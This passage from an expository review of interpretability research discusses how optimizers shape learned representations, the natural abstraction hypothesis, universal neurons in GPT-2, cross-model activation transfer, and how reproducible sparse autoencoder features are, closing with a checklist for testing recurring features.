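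Using more directions isn't always an advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on a task with related data held back, and the network applied what it had learned to the held-back data when trained with SGD but not with Muon. The two sets of findings are compatible, because extra directions can preserve details that a later task needs, such as the difference between two flowers, but can also let a network store separately what it could have represented with one shared code.

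### Optimizers as a design choice

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed and should choose them partly for the solutions they produce. The architecture determines which functions a network can represent, but the optimizer, the data and the rest of the training procedure limit which of those functions training can reach.

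Their main example uses Shampoo, an optimizer closely related to Muon. It multiplies a gradient matrix G on both sides by matrices built from past gradients, and if those contained only the current gradient, the update would be

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) · G · (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UVᵀ

which is idealised Muon's step. Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels shuffled differently. In each of ten trials, SGD, AdamW and Shampoo started from the same weights. Shampoo's networks remembered the earlier versions best, and their representations had a lower effective rank than the others'.

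Ruan and colleagues found the opposite for Muon. The tasks, network sizes and stopping rules all differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they count against any general rule that optimizers of this family produce higher-rank representations.

The optimizer can also make a network sparse, meaning that most of its weights are close to zero. If the optimizer multiplies each weight's gradient by the weight's size, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and deleting them later does little harm. Training this way is slower and needs careful tuning.

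Pascanu and colleagues adapted this optimizer from an earlier method that rewrote the weights instead. Suppose a network uses w = φ² and gradient flow acts on φ. By the chain rule, w changes at the rate −4w · dL/dw, exactly as if the optimizer had multiplied the gradient of w by 4w. The same change can count as a new architecture or a new optimizer, so the border between the two is partly a matter of description. They acknowledge this as an objection to their position, since rewriting the model might achieve whatever an optimizer does. It also complicates experiments that try to vary one factor at a time.

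### Neural collapse under different optimizers

After a classifier has fitted its training set, further training often produces a regular structure in its final layer called neural collapse. The representations of all the inputs in a class move to nearly the same point. Measured from the overall average, the class averages become equally long and spread out at equal angles, and the classifier's weight vectors line up with them. With ten equally common classes, the cosine between any two class averages approaches −1/9. Any two completely collapsed networks would therefore have the same similarity matrix, up to scale, after subtracting the overall average, so their CKA on the training inputs would be 1.

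Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, tested whether neural collapse happens with every optimizer. In about 3,900 training runs on three small image datasets, they varied the learning rate, momentum and weight decay. They concluded that networks trained with SGD and Adam collapse but those trained with AdamW do not, though AdamW differs from Adam only in how it applies weight decay. Adam adds the decay term to the gradient before rescaling it, which they call coupled decay, while AdamW shrinks the weights separately.

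To see why this matters, suppose there are three classes and the cross-entropy gradients of their scores for one training example are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These gradients always add up to zero, so SGD's gradient steps never change the sum of the classes' weight vectors. Weight decay then steadily shrinks that sum to zero, as full collapse requires. Sign descent replaces the gradients with −1, 1 and 1, which add up to 1, so each step can push the sum away from zero. Zhao and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, separate decay only stops this growth at a nonzero level. Coupled decay can eventually reverse the signs, and with a suitable learning-rate schedule the sum returns to zero.

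The table gives their measurements for a small ResNet. Lower values mean stronger collapse. The "best" runs are those whose weights and class averages matched most closely.

| Run | Spread within classes | Departure from equal angles | Mismatch with classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, standard settings | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Adam, standard settings | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW, standard settings | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
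| Adam, best run | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW, best run | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

Under standard settings, AdamW does worse than Adam on every measure. In AdamW's best run, however, the classes were tighter and the angles more even than in Adam's, and only the match with the classifier's weights was still poor. The similarity matrix depends on the positions of the representations, not on those weights, so AdamW can produce the shared geometry without meeting the full definition of collapse.

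Accuracy doesn't explain these differences. When Zhao and colleagues moved gradually from AdamW's form of weight decay to Adam's, keeping the total amount fixed, collapse became stronger while validation accuracy hardly changed. Two SGD runs with different momentum also reached almost the same training loss but different degrees of collapse. None of the optimizers produced clear collapse without weight decay. The regular geometry in these experiments therefore comes from both weight decay and the way the optimizer applies it.

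### What SGD, Adam and Muon have in common

All the optimizers in these comparisons use gradients, so when networks trained with different optimizers learn the same things, the cause may be a bias the optimizers share rather than the data or the architecture.

If the network f = u₁v₁ · colour + u₂v₂ · shape is again trained on red circles and blue squares, but with u₂ and v₂ both starting at exactly zero, then SGD, Adam and Muon all leave those two weights at zero, because the gradient of each is proportional to the other. Every successful run would classify a red square by its colour. Someone who compared only these three optimizers would conclude that the choice of optimizer made no difference, and might think the data caused the networks to use colour, although shape fits the data just as well. Guess and check would find networks that use shape. Real networks seldom start with weights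 of exactly zero, but a ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every training example is stuck in the same way.

The optimizers' solutions may also differ less than their update rules do. Wu and colleagues proved that practical Muon ends up with the same solution as gradient descent in linear classification, and they propose testing whether something similar happens late in the training of large networks.

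Ruling out a shared bias requires a method that doesn't use gradients, and the experiments with random and evolved networks covered only small tasks. Fu and colleagues partly controlled for this. Their frequency counts have the spikes without any training, so the spikes don't require gradient descent. For remainders, they tested PPMI, which builds word vectors from counts of how often words occur together. It scored 27.1 on the last digit, close to the 29.3 of word2vec, which learns its vectors by gradient descent. The study has no gradient-free counterpart to the transformer, which scored 85.4, so it remains unclear how much of that score depends on gradient descent.

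## What does this mean for interpreting what a model has learned?

Interpretability researchers examine a trained network's internals to work out what it has learned. When they find the same structure in many networks, they often conclude that the structure reflects something in the world, that findings about one network will hold for others, or that the structure is not an artifact of the tool used to find it. Any of these conclusions can be wrong if the networks or the tools share a bias.

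### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, gave the first conclusion its best-known form. The hypothesis makes three claims:

- For most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
- These summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, such as "tree" or "car".
- Many kinds of learning system come to use roughly the same summaries.

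For example, nobody can measure every molecule in a box of gas perfectly, and collisions quickly magnify any error. After a short time, only a few quantities, such as the gas's energy and volume, still help predict anything about it. Any system that has to predict the gas would benefit from learning those quantities, whatever optimizer was used to train it. If human concepts in general are like this, researchers could expect to find them inside AI systems. Wentworth thinks this would make it much easier to align those systems with what people want.

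The hypothesis doesn't require every learner to have every concept. In the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth gave the example of islanders near the equator who never see snow and so have no use for the concept. But natural concepts should be roughly discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow shouldn't have slightly different ones. One commenter doubted that concepts like justice are as natural as ones like tree, because they may depend on human social instincts. Another suggested studying the inductive biases of the loss and the learning algorithm, which might also affect what a system learns.

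*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one learner's concepts must be available to another. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observations, and each has a latent that accounts for everything the observations have in common. Alice's latent is "natural" if one could also work it out from either observation alone. The temperature of a gas is approximately natural in this sense, because two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature and are otherwise independent.

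The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent must determine it. Anything X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's latent, so his latent must contain the temperature, which they share. Only natural latents come with this guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's must be computable from either one.

This result doesn't depend on how Alice and Bob learned, so it would explain some shared structure without gradient descent. But it guarantees less than an interpretability researcher would like, because Bob may have no separate concept of temperature. If his latent is X₁, it contains the position and speed of every molecule in one part of the gas, and the temperature would have to be calculated from these. The guarantee can also fail when the two sets of predictions are only nearly equal, as they are for real networks, and some systems have no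 natural latent.

*Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* treats this kind of translation guarantee as one of three possible reasons for shared concepts. The others are the structure of the environment, as with the gas, and the structure of minds, if most low-loss networks organise their internals similarly. Nobody has yet shown that all three lead to the same concepts, but if they did, that would be strong evidence that the concepts are natural.

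### How much is recurrence worth as evidence?

Wentworth and Lorell cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as evidence that different networks converge on common concepts. But networks can agree because their data share a source, the people who chose what to photograph and write about. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence for convergence but points out that the mathematics behind the hypothesis identifies only how often things occur together in the data. The claim that this statistic reveals an underlying reality is a further interpretation.

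Networks trained in the same way can also share an artefact of the training. How much this weakens the evidence depends on how independent the training procedures are. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a feature reflects the world. If it does, every network will learn it. If it doesn't, any given training recipe (its data, architecture and optimizer) still has a 20% chance of producing the feature, and a recipe that produces it does so from every seed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the feature reflects the world is then

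0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q)

where q is the chance of seeing the same evidence if the feature is an artefact.

| Where the feature appears | q | Probability that it reflects the world |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.2 | 56% |
| Ten seeds, one recipe | 0.2 | 56% |
| Three independent recipes | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 97% |
| Three recipes with a common part | 0.101 | 71% |
| Any number of recipes with a common part | At least 0.1 | At most 71% |

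The second row has the same result as the first because the extra seeds use the same training recipe. The example assumes that the result isn't an accident of one run, but in practice extra seeds are useful for ruling that out.

In the last two rows, the recipes share a component, such as a gradient-based optimizer or text from the web, that has a 10% chance of producing the artefact in every recipe at once. The rest of each recipe can also produce it independently, with the total chance for each recipe kept at 20%. Adding more recipes with the shared component never raises the probability above 71%. Adding one recipe without it would raise the probability more than adding a hundred with it.

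Real features don't always divide neatly into facts about the world and artefacts. The first-layer profile that Chowers and Weiss found depends on both the properties of photographs and how long training lasts. The periods of 2, 5 and 10 in number embeddings reflect how people write numbers, which is a fact about the world but not about arithmetic.

A feature can also be real without recurring across networks. Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition networks used different frequencies when trained from different seeds, and each network needed its own frequencies to get the right answers. Someone who kept only the features common to all the networks would have discarded most of the features each one relied on.

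### Neurons shared between language models

Interpretability would be much more efficient if findings carried over from one model to another. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) trace this hope to a 2020 proposal by Olah and colleagues that similar features and circuits form in many different networks. If they do, researchers might compile something like a periodic table of circuits and consult it for each new model. If every model is different, studying one in detail by hand is less worthwhile, and automated methods make more sense.

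To test the idea, Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained on the same data from different random seeds. They recorded each neuron's activations over 100 million tokens and found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four models. They subtracted the best correlation that random mixtures of neurons would give from each match's correlation, and called a neuron universal if the difference averaged above 0.5 across the four models.

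In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The figure was similar for Pythia-160M and about 4% for the small GPT-2. The models within each comparison differed only in their seeds, so models from different developers would probably share even fewer neurons.

The neurons that did recur usually had a clear meaning. Some responded to a single word, others to text about medicine or to places in Canada, and 18 of the 26 letters had their own universal neuron. Researchers prefer to write about neurons they can interpret, and those are probably more universal than average, so published examples make models look more alike than they are.

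The models were more alike in where neurons with different roles appeared. In all five medium-sized models, neurons that make a particular set of tokens, such as years, more likely became increasingly common after about the middle layer. Near the end, neurons that make such a set less likely, called suppression neurons, outnumbered them. Gurnee and colleagues found much the same pattern in Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A researcher could therefore expect a new model of this type to have suppression neurons in its last layers, but not any particular one.

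*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Disabling them significantly increased the loss, which shows that the models use them. But Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so the fairest comparison is with the effect of disabling other neurons whose weights are just as large.

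### Moving an activation from one model to another

A stricter test is to put one model's activations into another and see whether they have the right effect. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tried this in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, using four models from different companies: Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base. The first three predict text from left to right, while the part of FLAN-T5 used here reads text in both directions.

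Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to convert one model's middle-layer activation for a question into another model's activation for the same question. For each of 20 new questions, the conversion counted as correct if the result was closer to the second model's activation for that question than to its activations for the other 19. Random guessing would be correct 5% of the time.

A second test used the converted activations. Cárdenas Piepereit gave the target model the prompt "Answer:" and, partway through the layers, replaced the model's activation at the last prompt token with the converted one. The model then generated 25 tokens. Cárdenas Piepereit fed this text back through the target model and checked which of the 20 questions the text's activation most resembled. The control repeated the procedure with the activation for a wrong question.

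| Source and target | Correct match before generation | Correct match after generation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 | 5% | Not tested | Not tested |

Similarity scores didn't predict these results. The neighbour overlap between Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 was within the range for the other pairs, but conversion between them did no better than chance. The conversion to Mistral worked as well as the conversion to Phi-3 but had no detectable effect on what Mistral wrote.

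Even in the one success, the activation conveyed something about the topic or form of the question, but usually not enough for Phi-3 to produce the answer. For example, after receiving the activation for a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, Phi-3 wrote about how many legs animals have.

The evidence is also thin. The 23.3% is 7 successes in 30 trials, which covered only 10 questions with three seeds each, so the successes could come from as few as three questions. The failures with Mistral are ambiguous too, because the layer may have been badly chosen or the compressed version of the model may have responded poorly to the change. Injecting Mistral's own activation for each question would help settle this. If that also had no effect, the problem would lie in the injection method rather than in a mismatch between the models.

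Some findings about how a network maps inputs to outputs carry over to other networks. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with two very different architectures that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. But networks that compute the same function can have different internals, so a circuit found in one generator may not exist in the other.

### Is the feature in the model or in the tool?

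Many recent claims about features depend on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Most of the weights z are zero for any given input. Researchers treat each direction d as a candidate feature and interpret it by looking at the text that makes its weight large. Some hope to list all of a model's features this way, which might let them check, for example, that the model will never lie.

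The autoencoder also learns by gradient descent from random starting weights, so it can have biases too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much those starting weights matter. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order. They then paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the weights that detect the feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and so did the weights that rebuild the activation.

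Only 42% of the features were shared between autoencoders. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Each comparison used a single model, so the differences must come from the autoencoders.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its partner in the other autoencoder responded to something unrelated. Training more autoencoders recovered some of the missing features, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight.

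The autoencoder's design also mattered. Agreement between seeds fell when the autoencoder had more features and rose when it trained for longer. It was higher with an older design, which penalises the total size of the weights z, than with a newer one that keeps only a fixed number of the largest weights. Earlier researchers had found over 90% agreement using smaller autoencoders of the older type. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an autoencoder can work well without finding reproducible features.

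Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the autoencoder's loss, which has many local minima. Symmetry could also contribute. Suppose a model's activations are spread evenly around a circle, and an autoencoder describes them with three directions 120 degrees apart. Rotating the whole autoencoder by 60 degrees doesn't change how well it reconstructs the activations. But each new direction is at least 60 degrees from every old one, so no pair has a cosine above 0.5, and by the 0.7 rule the two autoencoders share no features.

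Paulo and Belrose therefore treat the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. A feature's absence from one autoencoder is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Recurrence across autoencoders is better evidence that the model has it, but the limit from the Bayesian example still applies, because all these autoencoders are built on the assumption that only a few directions are active at a time.

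One group of researchers used a public collection of autoencoders to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, so some of the agreement between layers may come from the shared starting weights.

### Where do representations agree?

Some learned structure survives certain changes in training but not others, so calling it "universal" is too vague. Simon and colleagues propose finding the largest range of training settings over which models learn the same representations. They call these ranges "representation universality classes", by analogy with physics, where very different materials can behave identically near a phase transition because most of their details stop mattering.

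They argue that this would help because researchers who knew that two models belonged to the same class could apply a theory developed for one to the other. They also argue that behaviour common to many systems should have a simpler explanation than any single model does, because it can depend only on what those systems have in common.

Researchers could also use a theory of training to test the assumptions behind interpretability tools. Simon and colleagues list four: features correspond to directions, they are active on only a few inputs, they are located in particular parts of the network, and complex computations are built from simpler ones. Sparse autoencoders depend on the first two. Kumar and colleagues' fractured networks are a reason for caution about the fourth, since a network can handle one regularity with several separate mechanisms.

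The main obstacle is deciding what counts as the same representation. Simon and colleagues ask which similarity measures remain stable across training settings, and the answer could change which models belong to the same class. For example, Fu and colleagues' plain LSTM would be in the transformer's class by one measure and outside it by another. Researchers may therefore need to classify models separately for each kind of feature, and few of the class boundaries may coincide.

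### Checks for a recurring feature

A researcher who finds the same feature in several models can test what the recurrence means with the following checks, ordered roughly from least to most work.

1. Retrain the tool on the same model from several seeds. The result is also a baseline for comparing models. If two autoencoders share only 42% of their features on one model, an overlap of 40% between two models doesn't show that the models differ.
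2. Look for the feature with a different kind of tool. A linear classifier trained to detect it, for instance, doesn't assume that features are sparse.
3. Apply the tool to an untrained network with the same architecture. If the feature is there too, training didn't create it.
4. Change the feature's activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. If an activation from another model has no effect, try the model's own activation before concluding that the models differ.
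5. Count training recipes, not networks, and write down what the recipes have in common. Five models trained with Adam on web text may provide little more evidence than one.
6. Retrain a small model with one part of the recipe changed at a time. For the optimizer, include a method that uses no gradients if the task allows it. With text, simple counts of which words occur together can show whether the pattern is already in the data.
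7. Report the features that didn't recur, and how many candidates the search covered. A search through 100,000 features will turn up some impressive matches by chance.
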